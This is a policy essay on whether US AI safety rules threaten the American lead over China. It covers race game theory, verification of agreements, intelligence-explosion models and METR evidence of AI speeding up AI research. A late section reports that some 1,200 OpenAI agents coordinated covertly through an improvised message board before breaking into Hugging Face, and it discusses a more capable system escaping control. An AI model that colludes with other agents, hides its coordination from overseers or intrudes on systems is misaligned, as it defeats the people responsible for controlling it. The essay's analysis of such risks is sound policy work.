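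Compliance costs can add up quickly when a law covers many companies. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Even at the low end, $200,000 a year, a thousand companies would together pay as much as eight frontier developers spending Alexander's $25 million each. Such estimates are very uncertain. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports that officials expected a California rule on risk assessments to require 120 hours of work in the first year, while two language models estimated 400 to 580.

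Having many different state laws makes the problem worse. States passed at least 145 AI laws in 2025, according to a Fortune opinion piece, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026). It describes PerceptIn, a start-up that faced compliance costs of more than $344,000 per deployment, over twice its research and development costs, and later closed. One company is weak evidence, but Adam Thierer told Congress of a similar concern from Governor Jared Polis, who signed Colorado's original AI act and later its replacement. Polis worried that the original would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

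Rules on how AI is used can still be justified, because they prevent harms that rules on developers can't, such as discrimination by an employer. But someone who fears that China will adopt AI faster has more reason to worry about a badly written hiring law than about SB 53.

Permits and electricity probably matter more to frontier research than either kind of rule. Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if companies keep opening data centres, and connecting a new power plant to the grid can take longer than building a data centre. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier. Companies can avoid part of that wait by installing their own gas turbines, though these often need permits too.

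If a data centre waits six months for a permit or power line, the delay at that site is 40 times the 4.5 days that would be lost under Alexander's 2%. Other sites can make up some of the loss, but a lasting power shortage would slow progress. If it cut the growth of training compute from five-fold to 4.5-fold a year, American companies would lose about three and a half weeks every year. A government that mainly wanted to protect the lead would therefore gain more from speeding up grid connections than from repealing disclosure laws.

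## Whether American restraint changes what China does

A long American halt on training would use up most of the lead over China if Chinese companies carried on as before. Most opponents of restraint assume that they would, because they see the two countries as racing. If Beijing has a different goal, or if Chinese effort depends partly on what Washington does, the United States could lose much less by restraint.

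### What would make the contest a race

A race needs at least two parties who adjust their effort to each other, and a finish line where coming first brings something that coming second does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that there is no GDP race, because GDP has no clear finish line. In AI, they think the finish line would have to be a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination.

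The contest between the United States and China fits this definition only in part. American companies compete with one another at least as hard as with Chinese ones. A contest for customers has no finish line, since a company that loses them this year can win them back later. Superintelligence might be a finish line, but only if it allows one country to dominate the others. The two governments do respond to each other. Trump cites China when he resists new rules, and China has pushed harder to make its own chips since the export controls began. But a country can respond to export controls without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

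Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Some of this evidence looks weaker now that Beijing discourages its leading researchers from visiting the United States and has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Still, most of the leading Chinese developers continue to publish their weights, which would be odd if Beijing thought a decisive system was close.

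### What Chinese policy aims at

Chinese national policy focuses mostly on using AI widely and depending less on foreign technology. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields that include industry, science and public services. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and a strong focus on applications. That October, the Communist Party promised "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies in its proposals for the next five-year plan.

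Beijing's handling of American chips fits these priorities. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent cited a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chip and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, but Chinese regulators had also turned away Nvidia's weaker H20 chip. A government that expected a decisive AI system within two or three years would probably take every chip it could get.

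Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said since before the company became famous that its goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had by then promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. OpenAI committed to spending about as much on compute in 2026 alone. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so, like its American competitors, it benefits when customers expect great things of AI.

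Officials have sometimes used similar language. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government published measures to promote it a month later. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, and translators disagree about which the leadership meant.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found no evidence in China's rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources that it is racing to build AGI. In the autumn of 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. This is probably right about the central government. A secret programme would leave little trace in speeches, but it would need a large share of China's scarce chips, and the companies that lost them would notice.

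However, Chinese aims may matter less than they seem to, because a company could get close to superintelligence while pursuing only sales. Better coding agents are both a commercial product and a step towards AI that improves itself. An American halt would leave Chinese companies with the same commercial reasons to continue, but it might change whether the Chinese government decides to support them with money, chips and secrecy.

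### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory can make the argument about Chinese reactions more exact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the case for racing, then change its assumptions one at a time. Each number below is one country's payoff, and the game is the same for both.

| Assumption added | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
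| A race endangers both countries | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. If China restrains itself, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both restrained themselves.

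Adding a shared danger lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, but this alone does not change what either should do. The payoff for racing alone is still 4, so a country that expects its rival to show restraint should still race. In the paper, restraint becomes stable only after two more changes. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, and the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5.

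The second row assumes that a country racing alone runs no extra risk. That makes sense if the danger comes from two countries hurrying each other, but a danger that comes from the system being built also threatens a country racing alone. Suppose that any race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −10 to both countries, and keep the other payoffs from the top row. Racing alone is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Neither country would gain by racing while the other held back, so a large enough shared risk can make mutual restraint stable without any other change. If a catastrophe were no worse than losing the race, its probability would have to exceed 25% to have this effect.

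Mutual racing is also stable, because when the rival races, racing is worth 0.8 and restraint −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back only if it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above 82%. With the payoffs in the bottom row of the table, the threshold is one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so these thresholds are illustrations.

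In the game, each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. If Washington put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, racing alone would look worth about 3.9, and no Chinese promise would make restraint attractive. The same goes for Beijing. The game also treats the two countries as equals, although China is behind. A mutual halt would keep it behind, so Beijing would probably want something extra in return, such as access to chips.

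A more basic objection is that China may race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain of that, but they argue that nobody can be certain, and that American racing would make Chinese racing more likely by convincing Beijing that it had to keep up. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The best-documented Chinese reaction to American policy, the drive for self-sufficiency in chips, was a response to pressure, not to the pace of American AI development.

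### How much safety the competitors give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how many precautions teams will drop in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

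More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. The danger falls when differences in skill matter more than the speed a team can gain by cutting corners. Surprisingly, knowing where the teams stand can raise the danger. A team that doesn't know its position has a reason to be careful, because dropping a precaution would make its own victory more dangerous, and it might have won anyway. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that keeping the precaution could let the rival win.

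Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a margin *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival will stay behind as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*, which halves if the margin halves.

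The effect can be large. Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and their skill varies over a range four times as wide as the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill, the risk is about 8%. If each knows both teams' skill, it is about 23%.

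This result depends on the assumptions that the winner takes everything, that safety work always slows a team down, and that the teams can't make agreements. It also doesn't hold for every kind of information. When enmity is moderate and skill varies little, a team that already knows its own position can become safer by learning its rival's. But the model is a useful warning that leaderboards and intelligence reports showing a narrowing gap may frighten the leader into taking fewer safety precautions.

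In the model, a domestic law can also require safety precautions without changing who wins, even if the rival takes none, as long as they delay the leader by less than its lead. The United States can therefore use part of its lead for safety, and any delay from SB 53 is almost certainly shorter than that lead.

### The Washington summit and the meeting in Shenzhen

The two governments resumed discussing AI in September 2026, during trade talks held shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called this the first AI dialogue within the trade talks. Their diplomats had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

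Xi said at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written earlier that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders nevertheless agreed to establish a regular dialogue, with the next session due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

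The two governments' published terms differ. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American fact sheet doesn't define "incident". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). His remark suggests that the administration was not planning to negotiate binding limits.

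Bessent described a somewhat more ambitious agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

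Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Later in the same interview, he described a narrower promise, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Reuters' account of the interview, carried by AsiaOne, doesn't mention a session of the dialogue that was due that month. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

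### Why Beijing may distrust American calls for restraint

Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the rule would test the détente. Bessent treated the military pledge as separate from the competition and said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

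Chinese leaders have long described American technology policy as an attempt to hold their country back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". American proposals for a slowdown can look like another such attempt, because some of the people who make them also want to deny China chips. Dario Amodei, for example, has called both for a slowdown and for using the democracies' lead in AI to bargain for political change elsewhere. A Chinese official who has read both proposals could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is meant to preserve the lead.

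Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a racing country's priorities are to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Chip controls without binding domestic rules closely fit that description. If the United States limited its own companies, that would be some evidence that it isn't racing, although export controls at full strength would still be evidence that it is.

### What checking an agreement would require

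Each country's choice may depend on how far it trusts the other, so an agreement on anything important would need ways for each side to verify that the other is complying. Some of what that requires already exists.

| Task | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | A small number of manufacturers | Reliable counts of smuggled chips and of Chinese output |
| Find large data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | A way to find small or scattered sites |
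| See what the chips are doing | Research proposals | A method that both governments trust |
| Test finished models | Government testers in both countries | Shared tests and access to closed models |
| Report accidents | A planned channel and state reporting laws | A common definition of an incident |
| Punish violations | Sanctions and export controls | Penalties agreed in advance |

AI is much harder to count than missiles. ChinaTalk's highest figure for China's computing power is more than twice its lowest, and inspectors could not enforce a limit on such an uncertain total. The largest training runs are easier to find because they use so much power. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, spread over four months, draws about 33 megawatts before cooling, which is not unusual for a data centre. A run ten times as large would draw over 300 megawatts in the same period. An agreement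 could therefore limit the very largest runs much more reliably than it could enforce California's threshold. Negotiators would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

Finding the building is not enough, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. To tell which, inspectors would need records of the computation, and those could reveal trade secrets or military work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a central research problem is how to show that a developer is complying while revealing as little else as possible. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives another reason to limit what inspections reveal. If an inspection also showed how far the rival had progressed, the leader could become less careful, unless the agreement required the leader to keep its precautions.

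Testing is further along. American officials already test Chinese models because anyone can download the weights, but Chinese officials cannot examine the weights of GPT or Claude in the same way. The pledge on military decisions is much harder to check. An outsider can't see whether a human approved a strike, and an army could remove the approval step by changing its software.

### Whether domestic rules help or hurt American negotiators

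Domestic rules could make an American promise more believable. If Trump agreed with Xi that both countries would test every frontier model before release, he would probably need Congress to make American companies comply, since testing under his own order is voluntary. China already requires tests before public release. An American testing law would let the president keep such a promise, and would also provide trained inspectors and a procedure for reporting accidents. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could be a starting point for the channel with Beijing.

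Unilateral American restraint once helped produce an arms agreement, but it did not make the Soviet Union comply. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

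The opposing case is that if the United States stops training frontier models on its own, China gets the benefit without promising anything in return. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about them. It began to deploy them in 1983, and four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles of that type, with inspectors on site. NATO would probably have had less to trade if it had cancelled the missiles at the start. The same reasoning suggests that Washington should keep training frontier models until China agrees to stop. However, the tactic is riskier with AI than it was with missiles if the models themselves might get out of control.

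The more a rule requires the United States to sacrifice, the more bargaining power it gives away. SB 53 gives away very little, because China would concede almost nothing to have American companies publish safety plans. The law demands so little that it also does little to convince Beijing that Washington would accept a real sacrifice. Its main diplomatic value is in the reports and procedures that an agreement could use. A six-month halt would be a much stronger signal, but it would also give away much more bargaining power. China's best reply to a halt is to keep going if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but to stop too if it is a stag hunt and China believes that the Americans really have stopped.

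Congress could reduce this risk by making burdensome rules conditional. A law could authorise a limit on the largest training runs that would take effect when China adopted an equivalent one, and lapse if China broke it. American companies would lose nothing while they waited, and Beijing would know what it could get in return for its own limit. But a conditional rule does not reduce the danger from American systems until China acts, so this approach makes more sense for a halt than for safety tests that take a few days. Someone would also have to certify that China had complied, and no one can yet do that with any confidence for a limit on training.

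## What would make a lead in AI decisive

How much the United States would lose by falling behind depends on what being ahead is worth. The strongest claim is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Nick Bostrom's definition of this as an advantage great enough for "complete world domination".

Politicians who talk about winning the AI race usually mean something less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A company can have the world's best model and lose that position a month later. If American companies held 80% of the world market for AI, they would earn a great deal, but their customers could still switch. An economic edge can last for generations without giving the richer country control over the others. The United States has had the world's largest economy since the late nineteenth century, yet it spent four decades in a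 stalemate with the Soviet Union. Even victory in a war may not last, since the loser can rearm, as Germany did after 1918. All of these are worth having, and a rule that threatened one of them would have a real drawback. But the claim that no safety rule is worth any risk to the lead holds only if the lead could bring something close to Bostrom's advantage.

### Four conditions

An AI lead would be decisive only if all of the following held:

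1. The gap in capability is large enough to overwhelm the rival.
2. The leader's conversion time, the time it needs to turn better AI into power that the rival cannot offset, is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up or respond.
3. The leader is willing to use the advantage.
4. The rival cannot undo the result later.

A model is ready soon after training ends, but turning it into a new weapon or industry can take years. If a leader needs two years to turn a model into a new weapon, and a rival whose models are seven months behind works at the same speed, the leader will be the only one with the weapon for seven months. But when the leader's weapon is ready, the rival will already have had an equally good model for 17 months, and could have used it to look for countermeasures. If the rival needs only 15 months for the conversion, it will have the weapon two months before the leader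 does.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows why willingness to use a lead matters. From 1945 to 1949 no other country had the bomb, but the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building one. The best AI models, by contrast, belong to companies, so Anthropic or OpenAI could have a decisive system before the American government had any control over it.

The conditions apply to China too. If an American rule let Chinese companies move a month ahead, China would have the better model. But to dominate the United States, it would have to widen that lead until American companies could not catch up, with a fifth or less of the compute the United States has. Losing the lead would therefore not by itself give China a decisive advantage, unless something makes small leads grow.

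### What a seven-month lag amounts to

If capability doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months behind trails by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). One candidate for *d* comes from the non-profit METR, which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how far behind a country would be at that pace and at two faster ones.

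| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 7 months | 3.85-fold | 11-fold | 128-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

Recent estimates put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so at today's pace of progress, a model seven months behind could manage tasks of about seven hours.

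That does not make the better model 3.85 times as powerful, because the ratio depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, seven months of progress is worth about 8 points and the leading model scores 166, so it scores only 5% higher than a model seven months older. Neither figure is more correct than the other because, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same amount of extra heat.

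Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings have the same problem. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, but the points are a logarithm of the odds of winning, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord also compares METR's measure to the average time a machine runs between failures. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability goes ten times as long between mistakes. If it became perfect on the test, that time would be infinite, though the system might still be poor at everything else.

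How much power a lead in AI gives a country depends on what the extra ability lets it do. GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro could not breach, and that difference matters a great deal to an attacker. But both models may be good enough at drafting contracts, in which case even a large gap in ability would matter little.

### How an intelligence explosion could widen the gap

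In the right-hand column of the table, progress is faster, but the follower is no further behind in time. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested how progress might speed up. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The fullest recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. It focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. It estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. If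 models were as good as top researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on how much progress extra researchers bring (λ) and how quickly new ideas get harder to find (β). Chan and colleagues assume that the quality of AI software, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is the amount of research labour. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so the rate becomes proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

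Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Software efficiency has been doubling about every 4.5 months, and with these values each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

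Under the same assumptions, if China followed the United States along this path, always seven months behind, the gap in software efficiency would widen. American software would be about three times as efficient as Chinese software when full automation began, about six times as efficient after a year and roughly 50 times as efficient after 17 months.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the acceleration to spread to technology in general. Rendall and colleagues quote their conclusion that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of ordinary progress. This would shorten conversion time, since the leader could design new weapons and industries much faster, although it would still have to build them.

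An explosion would also have to end. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which progress accelerates as machines take over from people, continues for a while at a high but steady rate, and then levels off. The hardware, the training data or the design of the original system might set the ceiling, so it could be well short of the limits of intelligence. The follower would keep improving after the leader had stopped, and would catch up seven months later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, in a way the rival could not reverse after catching up.

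### Why the gap might stay small

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote one of the best-known critiques of the idea of an intelligence explosion, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), he and other sceptics argue that the case for an explosion rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, or about what intelligence would achieve in practice. Other fields provide good evidence of diminishing returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

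The natural reply is to cite the estimates of *r*, which are meant to measure diminishing returns in AI itself, but these estimates are weak. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would fade instead of exploding. The average value of λ also implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress. Ord's version of the model assumes they would make at most twice as much, since researchers duplicate some of one another's work. One possible cause, a problem Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that compute grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips.

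Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found a software explosion would be impossible if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, so nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Another obstacle is the tasks that AI cannot yet do. In a model by Tom Davidson and co-authors, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

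A compute bottleneck would weaken an intelligence explosion everywhere, but it would not necessarily help China. Ord describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which the amount of AI labour equals the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A country with a fifth of the leader's chips would have a fifth as many automated researchers, even with identical software. It would probably fall further behind unless it could copy the leader's discoveries.

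Another limit is what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. A large training run can take three months or more. Ord proves that if generations cannot get shorter than some minimum, capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however much each generation improves, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

Generation time determines how many generations ahead the leading country can get. A seven-month lead holds two full generations if each takes three months, but about 15 if each takes two weeks. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. This would be very little burden on them and would help the US government see whether an ordinary lead was becoming decisive.

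Leaks could shorten the lead no matter how fast research moves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand a determined, well-funded state. If China stole the leader's latest model every three months, it would never be much more than three months behind. If capability doubled every month, the gap would peak at about eight-fold instead of 128-fold. China would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model on, and a company that feared theft could use its own AI to improve its security.

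The follower's research would speed up too. A lag comes partly from the work of reproducing an advance, and AI can do that work. If Chinese engineers now need seven months to match an American result and AI makes them twice as fast, they will need three and a half. If AI also halves the doubling time, to 1.8 months, the ratio stays at 3.85. So faster progress widens the gap only if something, such as secrecy or a shortage of chips, keeps the lag from shrinking at the same rate. Whether that would happen is probably the most important uncertainty about whether a short lead could become decisive, and today's measured lags cannot resolve it.

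### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI now does much of the work inside the companies that build it. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent to more than 80%, according to company figures reported by Chan and colleagues. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. But code is only one input to progress, so these figures do not show how much faster the models are improving.

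The best evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment for the work except free use of Anthropic's models.

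*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

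Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Public models alone would suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

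Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, reasons backwards from the study's result. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding software improvements takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

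Cotra concludes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But the calculation also shows strong frictions, since a tenfold gain in labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress. On the same assumptions, a hundredfold gain in labour would make software improve only ten times as fast, even if ideas got no harder to find.

In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had since met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had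 said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reasonably concludes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

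All of this evidence is strongest for work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train a model on its own successes. In METR's second November report, Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgement by having models design new tests of AI ability and score philosophical arguments. METR's researchers considered none of the new tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored the arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to programming. If models stay weak at it, people will remain a bottleneck.

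A doubled pace of American progress could still change the contest with China. If American companies now gained 28 points a year on Epoch's index while Chinese companies, starting seven months behind, continued at 14, the gap would grow from 8 points to 22 in a year. The lag is usually measured by how long ago American companies were at the level Chinese companies have now reached, and by that measure it would rise only to nine and a half months. But Chinese companies, at their own pace, would need 19 months to reach the level American companies had attained by then, so the usual measure would understate a lead that was growing quickly. This is only a possibility so far, because METR studied one company and Chinese developers use AI for research too.

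### Whether the first country to build human-level AI would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a point at which the leader in AI wins, though proponents of racing often treat AGI as that point. They picture AI development as a ladder of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it would not follow that it could dominate one at level 29. If progress is fairly continuous, the first country to build AGI will face a rival with something almost as good. They add that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, and that a rival that feared domination could resort to sabotage.

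They also argue that, even if there is an intelligence explosion, a country has a decisive advantage only if its people still control the systems that provide it. An explosion would make control harder, because there would be less time to test each generation and people would understand less and less of how AI had built it. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 of them coordinated through an improvised message board even though they were supposed to work separately, according to Chan and colleagues. If a far more capable system escaped in this way, the country that built it would have no advantage over anyone.

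The best reply accepts that progress is continuous. A leader that climbs fast enough can reach level 30 while its rival is at level 15, without skipping a level. With a seven-month lead, it would need to climb about two levels a month, which matches a new generation every two weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of their reasons is conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly. Someone who sees even a 5% chance of such explosive progress can fairly say that the country should not want to be behind if it happens.

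The problem of control is harder to answer. A proponent can reply that AI will also speed up safety research, and that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to make its systems safe. Both may be true, but the reply depends on American companies doing that safety work when they are moving fastest and have the most to gain by skipping it, which is a reason to require it by law.

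## From an AI lead to economic advantage

Two theories differ on how much a country would gain economically from a lead of about seven months in AI. In the leading-sector theory, the country that first masters a new technology dominates the industries built on it, earns monopoly profits there and pulls ahead of its rivals. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead, in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, that the largest gains go to the country that spreads a technology most widely through its economy, whoever invented it.

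Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity. These keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions, according to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. AI seems to fit this description.

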